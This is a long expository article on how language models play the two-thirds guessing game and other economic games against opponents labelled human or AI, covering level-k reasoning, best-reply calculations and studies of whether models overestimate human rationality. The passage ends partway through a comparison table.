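# How language models' beliefs about a counterpart's rationality change their play toward AIs and people

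## Guessing games, levels of reasoning and best responses

Game theory studies choices whose outcome depends on what others choose. Economists have run its games with paid volunteers for decades, and in the last few years researchers have given the same games to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The prompt normally describes the model's counterpart, meaning the other player or players. The counterpart label is the wording that identifies them as people or AIs. Changing the label often changes how a model plays, even when the rules and the prize stay the same.

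The change is easy to see in the guessing game, where each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, usually two thirds, wins. The same model may guess about 20 against people and 0 against AIs, as happened in an experiment with 28 models. Either guess can be correct, because the winning number depends on what everyone else guesses. A player who expects different guesses from people and from AIs should answer differently, so the gap need not reflect an error or special regard for other AIs.

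A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what a player believes the counterpart will do. If that belief is wrong, a player can choose the best response to it and still lose. For a language model, "belief" can simply mean a forecast on which its guess depends. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each player, in which every action is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing only their own. Some games also have a dominant action, which does at least as well as any other whatever the counterpart does. A player who has one can ignore beliefs about the counterpart.

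### Why the equilibrium is 0

Economists also call the guessing game the p-beauty contest, where p is the fraction. The name goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 described newspaper competitions in which readers tried to pick the face closest to the average preference of the competitors.

For any p below 1, the game has a single Nash equilibrium, in which everyone chooses 0. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) gives a short proof. Suppose some players choose numbers above 0 in equilibrium, and let k be the highest. The average is at most k, so p times the average is below k, and the player who chose k could improve their chances by choosing a smaller number. That player is therefore not playing a best response, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

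A player can also get to 0 by ruling numbers out. With p = 2/3, the target cannot exceed 66.7, because the average cannot exceed 100. A guess above 66.7 never does better than 66.7 itself, so a rational player rules out everything higher. If she believes that the others are rational too, she expects none of them to guess above 66.7 either, and the highest possible target falls to 44.4. If she also believes that they believe this of one another, it falls to 29.6. Each further round multiplies the ceiling by two thirds and requires another layer of beliefs about beliefs. The ceiling drops below 1 only after twelve rounds. It falls all the way to 0 if rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

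Experimenters often allow only whole numbers. With p = 2/3, everyone choosing 1 is then also an equilibrium, as Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) note in *Strategizing with AI*, their study of language models in this game. So a model that answers 1 against other AIs has not necessarily reasoned worse than one that answers 0.

### Levels of reasoning

Hardly anyone works through twelve rounds. Nagel's simpler account of what people do is an early version of what economists now call level-k reasoning. A level-0 player guesses at random, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and replies with two thirds of 50, or 33.3. Level 2 replies to level 1 with 22.2, level 3 replies to level 2 with 14.8, and level 4 replies to that with 9.9. In general a level-k player chooses 50 × (2/3)^k, which shrinks toward 0 but does not reach it at any finite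 level. (These figures leave out the small effect of a player's own guess on the average.)

A player's level depends on what they expect of others as well as on their reasoning ability, so it should not be treated as a score for that ability. Grosskopf and Nagel (2007) explain in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?* that someone who can think only three steps ahead makes the same choice as a perfectly rational player who expects everybody else to think two steps ahead. They cite an analysis of the comments that newspaper readers sent in with their guesses. Almost half of the readers who commented argued that 0 was the equilibrium, but 80 percent of those chose another number because they expected others not to choose 0. Most of them still guessed below 10.

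A language model's guess of 22 against people is ambiguous in the same way. But if the same model guesses 0 when its opponents are labeled "AI", it can evidently produce the equilibrium answer, so its own limited reasoning is a less likely explanation for the 22.

### What people choose

Nagel ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people for a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about $13 at the time). First-round guesses averaged 27.05 in the sessions with p = 1/2 and 36.73 in those with p = 2/3. Nobody chose 0, and only 6 percent chose a number below 10. Almost half of the guesses were near level 1 or level 2, and 6 to 10 percent were at level 3 or higher.

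Anyone who trusted the theory and guessed 0 in the first round would have lost. Given what the others guessed, the best choice was about 13.5 with p = 1/2 and about 25 with p = 2/3. Both numbers are near the level 2 guess, and between a quarter and a third of the participants guessed near that level. The same groups then played three more rounds. Nagel wrote all the guesses on the blackboard after each round, and the guesses fell. By the fourth round, more than half of the participants in the p = 1/2 sessions guessed below 1, though only three out of 48 chose 0. The guesses were heading toward 0, but 0 was still not the best reply because the winning number stayed a little above it.

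Experts guess lower than students on average, but still above 0. Grosskopf and Nagel (2008) tested both in *The two-person beauty contest*. In groups of 18 with p = 2/3, first-year students guessed 29.31 on average and audiences at academic conferences guessed 18.98, according to the figures Alekseenko and colleagues give for these experiments.

### The best reply to a group

Suppose that there are n players, and that one of them expects the other n − 1 to guess m on average. Choosing p times m is nearly right. It leaves out the player's own guess, which also counts in the average and, being low, pulls the target down. Write x for that guess. The others' guesses add up to (n − 1)m, so the average of all n guesses is [(n − 1)m + x]/n. To land exactly on the target, x has to equal p times this average:

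x = p[(n − 1)m + x]/n

Multiplying both sides by n and collecting the terms in x gives x(n − p) = p(n − 1)m, and therefore

x = p(n − 1)m/(n − p)

Correcting for a player's own effect on the average makes little difference in a large group. With 18 players, p = 2/3 and m = 30, the best response is 19.6, compared with 20 from the shortcut p × m. With three players, it is 17.1. Nagel saw no sign that her participants tried to calculate this correction, and in groups of their size they lost little by ignoring it.

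A newcomer who joins 17 people like those in the experiments should reply roughly as follows:

| The other 17 players | p | Their mean guess | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in Nagel's sessions | 1/2 | 27.05 | 13.1 |
| Participants in Nagel's sessions | 2/3 | 36.73 | 24.0 |
| First-year students | 2/3 | 29.31 | 19.2 |
| Conference audiences | 2/3 | 18.98 | 12.4 |

A guess of about 20 is thus close to the right answer against first-year students but too high against a conference audience. If a player is sure that all 17 others will choose 0, then m = 0 and the player should also choose 0, since any higher guess would lose. The model that guesses 20 against people and 0 against AIs could be applying one rule to two different forecasts, which may or may not be accurate.

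The formula gives a guess that matches the expected target, but the chance of winning also depends on how widely the other guesses spread. If p = 2/3 and 17 others all guess 30, any whole number from 9 to 29 wins. If their guesses are instead 6, 9, 12 and so on up to 54, the average is still 30, but only 19 and 20 win outright, because other players' guesses are now close to the target on either side. A player is usually also unsure of m, so a guess aimed at the expected target may be some way from the actual one. A full best response would account for the whole range of guesses the others might make. The formula uses only their mean, so a guess a few points away from its answer need not be a mistake.

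### Two players

With only two players and p below 1, 0 is a best guess whatever a player believes about the other. The target is p times the midpoint between the two guesses, so it lies below the midpoint and closer to the lower guess. A guess of 0 therefore beats any positive number and ties with another 0.

If p is 2/3 and the counterpart picks 30, a guess of 0 makes the average 15 and the target 10. The guess of 0 wins because it is 10 away from the target, while 30 is 20 away. A guess of 15, which is what the formula gives, would also have won, and so would 29. Game theorists call 0 only weakly dominant because it never does worse than another guess but does not always do better. It can do better when the forecast is wrong. If the counterpart picks 10 instead of 30, for example, 15 loses and 0 still wins.

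None of this holds with three players. If the other two choose 10 and 50, a player who guesses 0 brings the target to 13.3 and loses to the player who chose 10.

No doubt about the counterpart can justify choosing a positive number in the two-player game, so the game separates a failure of reasoning from a doubt about others. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) use it this way in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, as one of three tests to identify strong strategic reasoners. Most people fail it. Alekseenko and colleagues report that in the 2008 experiments, 10 percent of the students and 37 percent of the conference audiences chose 0. The students' average guess was higher with two players (35.57) than with 18, although the two-player game is easier to solve.

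In their 2007 paper, Grosskopf and Nagel had pairs of students play the two-player game ten times. When both players saw the other's number after each round, 25 out of 34 chose 0 in the tenth round. With no feedback, 13 out of 52 did. The students then played in a larger group, and most of those who had received full feedback raised their guesses, as players should if they understand the game and doubt that the others do. But students who played in the larger group first also raised their guesses when they moved to two players, where a positive number makes no sense. Grosskopf and Nagel conclude that positive guesses in large groups come mainly from the players' own limited reasoning and much less from doubts about others. Their participants were first-year students without training in game theory, however, and the newspaper readers who named the equilibrium and then avoided it are good evidence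 that doubt affects some people's guesses.

### How people adjust to an opponent's ability

Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012), in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, found that the level of reasoning people use in the two-thirds game depends on how sophisticated they believe their opponents are. Participants guessed lower against graduate students than against undergraduates.

Not everyone adjusts their guesses to their opponents' ability. Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, gave 780 people a nonverbal reasoning test, sorted them into high and low scorers, and put them in groups of three for ten rounds with p = 0.7. Participants knew their own category and those of the other two in their group. By the paper's estimates, high scorers played at a higher average level when their opponents were abler, while the average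 level of low scorers did not change with their opponents' ability. Fehr and Huck (2015), in *Who knows it is a game?*, found a similar divide after asking participants about their beliefs about others' ability. Guesses reacted strongly to these beliefs among participants above a certain threshold of cognitive ability, while guesses from those below it ranged over the whole interval and were unrelated to their beliefs.

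Failing to adjust cost participants money. In Gill and Prowse's mixed groups, low scorers earned an average of $7.75 less than they would have at the most profitable level of reasoning against the same opponents, and high scorers earned $4.61 less. The typical participant in the experiment earned about $20 on top of the show-up fee.

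## How models play when told they face people or AIs

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave the two-thirds guessing game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kim asked each model to imagine playing "Guess 2/3 of the Average", stated the rules, and asked how it would choose its number to have the best chance of winning. The prompts differed only in whether they described the opponents as "humans", "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Each model answered each version 50 times, for 4,200 answers in all.

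The game was imaginary, with no other guesses and no prize, and the prompt did not give the number of players. The models had to write out their reasoning before giving their number. Kim ran the models that can reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o3 and gpt-5, at their highest reasoning settings and left the others at their defaults.

### What the models guessed

Kim summarizes each model by its median guess under each label, because many models' answers split between 0 and some higher number, and a mean would describe neither. By Kim's criteria, 21 of the 28 models distinguish between opponents. The median across those 21 was 20 against humans, 0 against other AI models and 0 against "AI models like you". Four models show how much the behavior varied:

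| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| gpt-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Kim sorts the models into three profiles. Twelve models, including gpt-5, had a median guess of 0 under both AI labels and between 12.5 and 22 against humans, which Kim calls "quick Nash convergence". Another nine, including claude-sonnet-4-5 and gpt-4o, showed "graded differentiation". They guessed lower against AIs than against humans, but their median stayed above 0 under at least one AI label.

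The remaining seven models, which Kim labels "absent/anomalous", have little in common. The medians of claude-3-haiku (33) and claude-3-5-haiku (22) were the same whatever the label, as was that of gpt-3.5-turbo. The median of gpt-4.1-nano didn't change either, but it was 0 even against humans. The median of claude-3-5-sonnet fell from 17 against humans to 15 against other AI models, a drop so small that it could be due to chance.

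The last two, gemini-2.0-flash and gemini-2.0-flash-lite, guessed significantly lower against other AI models than against humans. Kim left them out of the 21 because they guessed higher against "AI models like you" than against "other AI models" (10.5 compared with 10 for gemini-2.0-flash). With these two included, 23 of the 28 models guessed lower against AIs than against humans.

To be included in Kim's group of 21, a model had to guess significantly lower against other AI models than against humans, among other conditions. This guaranteed that all 21 would show a drop, which Kim treats as a sign of consistency. The figures for all 28 models are a better guide. Their medians fall by 12.4 points on average, which is still a large shift, compared with 15.6 points among the 21.

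Kim's conclusion that the shift comes with greater ability is less certain. Older and smaller models make up most of the seven that Kim excluded, but gpt-4 and claude-3-opus, both among the older models, guessed lower against AIs, and the much newer gpt-4.1-nano did not. The company also seems to matter, since eleven of the 12 models that dropped to 0 come from OpenAI or Google. The twelfth is Anthropic's claude-haiku-4-5, while the larger claude-sonnet-4-5 stayed at 9. Newer models were also more likely to run with a large reasoning budget, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a better model from that of more reasoning.

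### The extra step for "AI models like you"

Kim takes the difference between the two AI labels as evidence that models rank themselves above other AIs, but the difference is small. Among the 21 models, the median guess was on average 1.15 points lower against "AI models like you" than against "other AI models". This gap comes entirely from nine models, because the other 12 already had a median of 0 and could go no lower. The mean guess did change for some of the 12. For example, gpt-4.1's mean fell from 5.10 to 0.86 because fewer of its guesses were above 0.

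Selection matters more here than it did for the human label, because Kim's 21 models exclude any whose median was higher against "AI models like you" than against "other AI models". Across all 28 models, the average gap shrinks to 0.45 points and is no longer significant under Kim's test (t is about 0.8, down from 2.97). Most of this change comes from one model, gemini-2.0-flash-lite, whose median rose from 3 to 15. The ranking of "self" above "other AIs" is not well established, since it depends on leaving out that model, even though one could reasonably dismiss it as a weak model that misread the prompt.

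*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) tested models in a public goods game, in which players decide how much to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. It compared what models contributed when told they were playing "another AI agent" with what they contributed when told they were playing themselves. The direction of the effect depended on the model and its instructions, so this game gives no firmer support for a general effect than the earlier evidence. Under one pair of instructions, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 less on average when told it was playing itself, and under another it contributed 3.0 more.

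### From a guess to a belief

If a model best-responds, dividing its guess by p gives roughly the average it expects from the others. With p = 2/3, a guess of 20 implies that it expects an average of about 30.

For a group of n players, turning round the exact formula gives

m = x(n − p)/[p(n − 1)]

where x is the player's guess and m is the average it expects from the others. A guess of 20 then implies an expected average of 30.6 with 18 players and 35 with three. Since Kim's prompt left the number of players open, the forecast behind a guess of 20 could be anywhere from 30 to 35. The range is narrow enough not to matter much, provided that the model has more than two players in mind. With two, no forecast justifies a guess of 20.

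By this method, gpt-4o's forecast of the average choice is about 33 for humans, 22.5 for other AI models and 16.5 for AI models like itself. The forecasts for claude-sonnet-4-5 are 30, 13.5 and about 11. For gpt-5, they are about 33 for humans and 0 for AIs. The forecasts for humans are within the range of what people have chosen in experiments, though it is unclear which people are the right comparison.

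The same calculation implies that gpt-3.5-turbo expected everyone's guesses to average 75. No plausible group would average 75, and a much simpler explanation is that the model picked the middle of the range without thinking about its opponents. The calculation assigns a belief to any guess, even one that wasn't based on a belief. It is valid only if the model is best-responding, and the guess alone cannot show whether it is.

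A guess of 0 implies a much stronger belief about the other players than a guess of 20. If guesses are whole numbers, 0 is the closest choice to the target only when the expected average is below 0.75. Suppose a model plays 17 others, of whom 16 guess 0 and one guesses 22. The target is then a little over 0.8, so the model would do better to guess 1 and win outright than to guess 0 and share the win with 16 others. A model that chooses 0 as a careful best response must therefore expect practically every other AI to guess 0 too. Kim's data give some reason to doubt that they would, since several of the 12 models sometimes guessed above 0 themselves, though how AIs actually play against one another is a separate question.

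The medians also don't show how much a model's answers to the same prompt varied. Against other AI models, gpt-5-nano had a median of 0 and a mean of 3.62, and gpt-4 had a median of 1 and a mean of 5.12. If some answers are 0 and others are well above it, the model has no single forecast behind its answers. It may be uncertain about its opponents, or it may reason differently each time.

Kim did not ask the models what average they expected. The published data include the models' written reasoning before each guess, but the paper reports no analysis of it. Reading that reasoning would help identify what they expected, although it does not always reflect how a model chose its number.

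Researchers can ask a model for its forecast separately from its decision, as Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) did in a trust game in *Social Priors*. In the game, a model starts with $10 and sends some of it to another player. The money triples on the way, and the other player may return part of it. The researchers also asked the model how much it expected to get back if it sent the full $10.

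Their results also show that a model's choices can be a poor guide to its forecasts. They had trained copies of one model, Qwen3-32B, on invented documents that portrayed users of AI assistants as either helpful or exploitative. Both versions then faced a user of AI assistants with a record of ten fair exchanges. Both said they expected to get back about $15, but the version trained on the exploitative portrayal sent $3.70 and the other sent about $8.60.

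Motives such as generosity or caution can affect how much a player sends in a trust game. They matter less in a guessing game, where the only stated aim is to win, so Kim's guesses are better evidence of belief than the amounts sent in a trust game would be. But a model can still fail to act on its own forecast, as *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found in other games.

### Textbook answers

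The models may have repeated familiar answers instead of making a forecast. The two-thirds game, which Kim's prompt names, is a standard example in textbooks, lectures and popular articles. Explanations of it usually include both 22, the level 2 answer and a common description of what real people choose, and 0, the equilibrium for perfectly rational players. A model trained on many such explanations could associate "humans" with 22 and "AI" with 0.

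The guesses fit this account well. Against humans, 14 of the 21 models had a median between 20 and 22. Against other AI models, 12 had a median of exactly 0. The three older models whose guesses did not depend on the label had medians of 50, 33 and 22, which are the level 0, level 1 and level 2 answers. Three independent forecasts would be unlikely to match those numbers.

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) illustrates the problem of memorization with an economics student who has learned by heart that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and who gives that answer whenever the game comes up in an exam. This works until the exam changes the payoffs. The paper argues that language models are often more like a good student, who can adapt, and that memorization is harmful only when it is this shallow. Testing whether a model has understood the guessing game or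 memorized it therefore requires changing the rules, which Kim did not do.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) provides some evidence that models give stock answers. Teo ran six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model on the same game. Human guesses spread over several levels, but each model's guesses clustered at one or two points. The largest model answered 44.44 almost every time, even when Teo raised the randomness of its output. 44.44 is a best response only for a player who expects an average of about 67. But it is also the highest number left after two rounds of ruling numbers out, so it appears in standard explanations of the equilibrium.

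Teo argues more generally that a model retrieves a level of reasoning associated with the type of game rather than working one out for the particular game. The main test of this was a public goods game over several rounds. The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, which is sensible because cooperation can then bring later gains. But it also kept contributing in a round it was told was the last, when no later gains were possible. Teo concludes that the model responded to the type of game and not to which round it was in.

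Teo's draft covers one family of fairly small models from before 2025, and it does not vary whether the opponents are people or AIs. Teo also notes that larger models in other research do stop cooperating in the last round. The result makes it plausible that weak models give stock answers, but it does not show that gpt-5 relies on them.

Alekseenko and colleagues tested more capable models. According to HSE University's account of the research, the models guessed close to 0 against participants in game theory conferences and much higher against first-year undergraduates. The difference looks like adjustment to the opponent, though a guess close to 0 fits the reputation of game theorists better than their play. The best reply to the conference audiences in the original groups of 18 was about 12. The models also failed to identify the dominant strategy in the two-player game, which should have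 been easier for a model that worked out its replies.

In Kim's table, four of Anthropic's models (claude-sonnet-4, claude-opus-4, claude-opus-4-1 and claude-sonnet-4-5) had medians against other AI models that do not look memorized. These medians, from 8 to 9, fall between level 4 (9.9) and level 5 (6.6), and no textbook gives them as the answer. They look more like the result of forecasting that most AIs will guess low and some will not. The stock-answer explanation is therefore strongest for the models that drop from about 22 to 0, which also have the most striking results.

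The two explanations also overlap. A model may pick the textbook equilibrium because it associates AIs with perfect rationality, and that association is a crude belief about AIs even if the model never forecasts an average. Under the stock-answer account, though, the guess would not change properly if the game did.

A researcher could test this by changing the rules so that the familiar answers are wrong. For example, the winner could be whoever comes closest to 10 more than two thirds of the average. The equilibrium is then 30, because two thirds of 30 is 20, and adding 10 gives 30 again. The level 2 answer is 38.9. A model that reasons about its opponents should guess around 39 against people and 30 against AIs that it considers fully rational. A model that repeats answers from its training data would still tend toward 22 and 0. The two-player game with the original rules is another test,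 because a model that recognizes its dominant action there should guess 0 whether it is told it faces a person or an AI.

### "More rational" and "self-aware"

Kim concludes more broadly from the experiment that most advanced models are self-aware. The paper defines self-awareness as the capacity to adjust strategic reasoning to the type of opponent, and Kim makes clear that this refers to behavior, not consciousness. The definition is still much broader than the usual meaning of the word, because a model can respond to a description of its opponents with a view of them and no view of itself.

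People adjust to their opponents too. Barak and Costa-Gomes found that they guess lower against language models than against other people, but nobody would call that a test of the participants' self-awareness. The models that guessed lower against conference audiences than against first-year students were also distinguishing between two groups of humans that didn't include them. Kim's definition also gives strange results in some cases. It classes gpt-4.1-nano as lacking self-awareness because it chose the equilibrium against everyone, and gemini-2.0-flash because of a half-point difference between two AI labels.

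Kim's best argument for the stronger reading is the additional drop in guesses for "AI models like you", since this label does refer to the model itself. But the drop is small and has a simpler explanation. A model can expect opponents like itself to reason as it does. If it considers guessing 20, it can expect them to consider 20 too, which makes about 13 a better guess, then 9, and so on down to 0. "Like you" makes the opponents easier to predict, but it does not imply that the model ranks itself above other AIs, and the model is never asked to compare itself with them.

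*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that level-k models assume each player considers its own reasoning deeper than that of others. Under that assumption, anyone who guesses 22 ranks themselves above their opponents. Kim finds the same self-ranking in models that guess 20 against humans and describes it as a strong prior about "human inferiority", but the analysis would find it in almost anyone who plays the game well.

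The claim that models expect AIs to be more rational than people is narrower and easier to defend than the claim of self-awareness, because it requires only that models hold different beliefs about the two kinds of opponents. The data don't establish even this, since the guesses show at most that models expect lower numbers from AIs. Rationality is one reason to expect lower numbers, but a perfectly rational player who faces ordinary students will guess about 20. A model might also expect 0 from other AIs because it expects them to repeat the textbook answer, which would make them predictable without making them especially rational.

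### Other wordings, games and models

Kim words the AI labels in two ways. The prompts printed in the methods section use "other AI models" and "AI models like you", but the results section uses "advanced AI models" and "advanced AI models like you". "Advanced" suggests a skilled opponent, so some of the drop might be a response to that word rather than to the opponents being AIs. The models probably received the printed prompts, and the published code should show which wording was used.

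The experiment also used one game and one style of prompt. Fifty answers to the same prompt measure how much a model varies on that wording, but not whether a paraphrase would produce the same gap. Kim acknowledges that the phrase "like you", the required answer format and the instruction to "take a deep breath and think step-by-step" may have affected the results. The 28 models are not independent tests either, because they come from three companies and models from the same company tend to share much of their training.

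As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of Kim's experiment, rerun it on models released in 2026, or analyzed the reasoning the models wrote down. The newest models in the experiment date from autumn 2025. There is good evidence that models of that generation guess lower against AIs on this prompt, but very little about their successors.

Studies of other games also use human and AI labels, but none isolates the effect of beliefs about rationality. Kumar and colleagues described the other player in their trust game as a person, an AI-assistant user or an AI agent. They were studying how training affects trust, so they mainly compared differently trained copies of a model. When the other player had no record, the copy trained on helpful users sent more than the copy trained on exploitative users, and the difference was smaller toward AI agents than toward people.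 Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, had AI agents divide points between two recipients. The agents favored their own group over another group of agents, but not over a group of humans. The recipients made no choices, so beliefs about their rationality were irrelevant.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) includes a version of the two-thirds game built from people's recorded choices on MobLab, an online platform for economic games. It notes that few earlier studies had models play against such records. These records could help researchers build a better test, one that scores a model's answers by how often they win against real guesses.

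*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, in other games against opponents at ten levels of reasoning. The prompt either describes how deeply the opponent reasons or gives only a sample of its past moves, from which the model has to infer the level. A separate AI judge extracts the values stated in the model's written reasoning without seeing the opponent's description or the model's final choice. The prompts don't label the opponents as human or AI. If a researcher added those labels and kept the past moves the same, any difference in play between the two labels would come from the label itself.

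## Whether models overestimate human rationality

A model that guesses 20 against people and 0 against AIs apparently predicts that people will choose higher numbers than AIs, but that prediction may still be wrong. The most direct evidence comes from choices between gambles, which involve no counterpart. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to predict what people had chosen in thousands of such problems. They concluded that the models overestimate how rational people are.

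### Predicting choices between gambles

The human data came from choices13k, a dataset of about 13,000 problems that each offer two gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. Liu and colleagues used 9,831 of the problems, leaving out those that hid the probabilities or gave participants no feedback.

Their standard of rationality was expected value. To apply it, multiply each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each gamble, and choose the gamble with the higher total. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, their predictions of people followed this rule more closely than people did:

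| | Correlation with expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People's own choices | 0.48 | |

GPT-4o's correlation of 0.94 means it predicted the gamble with the higher expected value in about 97 percent of the problems. The correlation for people corresponds to about 74 percent if it is based on what most participants chose in each problem, as the reported errors suggest.

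The comparison has a weakness, because the models named one gamble per problem while people's answers were split. A forecaster who can name only one gamble should name the more popular one, so if 60 percent of people chose the better gamble in every problem, a perfect forecaster would always predict the better gamble and appear to think people never erred. But if the majority chose the worse gamble in about a quarter of the problems, a good forecaster should have predicted the worse gamble about as often, and GPT-4o did so in only 3 percent. Liu and colleagues avoided this difficulty by also asking for the percentage of people who would choose each gamble. GPT-4o's percentages still correlated more strongly with expected value (0.85) than with people's choices (0.58).

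The finding that models overestimate human rationality applies only when they reason step by step before answering. When they answered immediately, the correlation with expected value was 0.41 for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.28 for GPT-4o, both lower than for people's own choices. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's immediate answers. The best fit was a mixture in which the model usually treated people as roughly rational but sometimes ignored the probabilities altogether, so the lower correlations did not come from a better understanding of human error.

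The researchers also varied who was choosing. Specifying the person's age and gender made almost no difference, but replacing the person with a monkey did. GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions for monkeys correlated at 0.87 with expected value, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for the men and women in the same test. The predictions for monkeys also correlated better with people's actual choices (0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55). So the model can predict less rational behavior when the chooser is described as a monkey, and its predictions of people would have been more accurate if it had done the same for them.

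In a test that varied the randomness of the output, GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions had a correlation of only about 0.54 with expected value, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. Two of the values in that test also appear in the neighboring table of correlations with people, so the discrepancy may come from a copying error.

### Risk aversion and the payment rule

Expected value is a narrow standard of rationality. Suppose someone prefers a certain $5 to an even chance of $12, which is worth $6 on average. She gives up a dollar of expected value to avoid risk, which most economists would not call a mistake. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses the more usual definition, that a rational person maximizes expected utility and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. Utility is the value a person places on an outcome, and it need not rise in proportion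 to the money. If her utility is the square root of the dollar amount, the certain $5 has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of only 1.73, so choosing the $5 is rational under this definition.

A model that ignores risk aversion is still wrong about people, but about their tastes rather than their reasoning. Liu and colleagues' correlations cannot separate these two kinds of mistake. Some human choices also violate expected utility. Bini and colleagues quote a classic pair of questions by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In one, people receive $1,000 and then choose between a certain $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the other, they receive $2,000 and then choose between a certain loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both questions offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or equal chances of $1,000 and $2,000.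 Most people take the certain amount in the first question and the gamble in the second, which no consistent attitude to risk can explain.

The prompt's wording is another problem because it describes a person who chooses "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model that takes this literally has a reason to predict that the person will choose the option with the higher expected value, whatever it believes about people in general.

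According to the same prompt, the person receives 10 percent of the outcome as a bonus, or nothing if the outcome is negative. Under that rule, the option with the higher expected value does not always pay the larger bonus on average. For example, a certain $5 has a higher expected value than an even chance of winning or losing $20. But the certain $5 pays a bonus of 50 cents, while the gamble pays $2 half the time and nothing otherwise, or $1 on average. A person who cared only about money should take the gamble. In problems with possible losses, some of the choices that count as irrational in this comparison may therefore have been the more profitable ones.

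These objections cast more doubt on the word "rational" in the paper's title than on the finding. The models did predict people badly, and they erred toward a simple calculation that people often don't follow. However, the models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the study did not directly test how they expect people to reason about one another.

### Inferring preferences from choices

Liu and colleagues also tested the models in the opposite direction, showing them a person's choice and asking what it revealed about that person's preferences. They adapted an experiment by the psychologists Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp, in which participants ranked 47 choices between bags of candy by how strongly each suggested that the person choosing liked a particular candy, X. Every chosen bag contained X.

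Taking a bag with only X over a bag with both A and B is good evidence of liking X. Taking X when there was no other bag is no evidence at all. A standard way to formalize this is to assume that people usually, though not always, choose what they value most. If U_j is the total value of the candies in bag j, the probability of choosing that bag is

P(choose j) = exp(U_j) / Σ_k exp(U_k)

where the sum runs over all the bags on offer. Suppose that A and B are each worth 1. Someone who values X at 1 would choose it over both of them 27 percent of the time, and someone who values it at 3 would do so 73 percent of the time. Seeing the choice therefore makes the higher value 2.7 times as likely, relative to the lower one, as it was before. When only one bag is on offer, the probability of choosing it is 100 percent at any value, so the choice changes nothing.

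The models compared the 47 choices in all 1,081 possible pairs, and the researchers turned the results into a ranking. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's and at 0.95 with the ranking from one version of the rational model. People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with that version. When electric shocks replaced the candies, GPT-4o's correlation with people fell to 0.87. Without step-by-step reasoning, its correlation with people was 0.65 for candies and 0.51 for shocks.

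Liu and colleagues conclude that models, like people, interpret others' behavior by assuming it is rational. This would explain why a model's picture of people can seem natural to users but predict behavior poorly. The candy experiment cannot show that the assumption is wrong, however, because nobody knew how much the imagined person liked each candy. The formula also allows for frequent mistakes, so a model can infer that people tend to like what they choose and still have a realistic view of human reasoning. The claim that models overestimate people's rationality therefore depends on the results from the gambles.

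People may also overestimate one another's rationality in gambles. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people predicted that others would be closer to risk-neutral than they really were. Liu and colleagues did not collect human predictions for their own problems, so it is unclear whether the models' error is larger than people's would have been.

### The guessing game against human opponents

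Predicting how people will play a guessing game requires predicting how they reason about others as well as how they calculate. Alekseenko and colleagues reran 16 versions of the game from five published studies, replacing one human participant with a language model. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, and each model answered each version 50 times. The opponents included first-year students, conference audiences, and people who were angry or sad.

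The models mostly guessed lower than the original participants had. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that language models tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. Teo similarly compares the models' guesses of around 18 with the human average of 37 to show that capable models play near the equilibrium.

Comparing a model's guess with the human average doesn't show whether the model overestimates people, because the best reply to a group is well below the group's average. In a group of 18, the average guess from Nagel's two-thirds sessions would be the best reply only if the others' guesses averaged 56. The typical participant therefore guessed too high, either because they underestimated the others or because they did not think about them. A model that sees its opponents as more sophisticated than human players do could be right.

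The better comparison is with the best reply to what people chose. Four of the 16 versions have 18 players and a published human average, so the reply can be calculated:

| | Nagel's students, p = 1/2 | Nagel's students, p = 2/3 | First-year students, p = 2/3 | Conference audiences, p = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 27.05 | 36.73 | 29.31 | 18.98 |
| **Best reply** | **13.1** | **24.0** | **19.2** | **12.4** |
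| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 22.0 | 26.1 | 20.5 |
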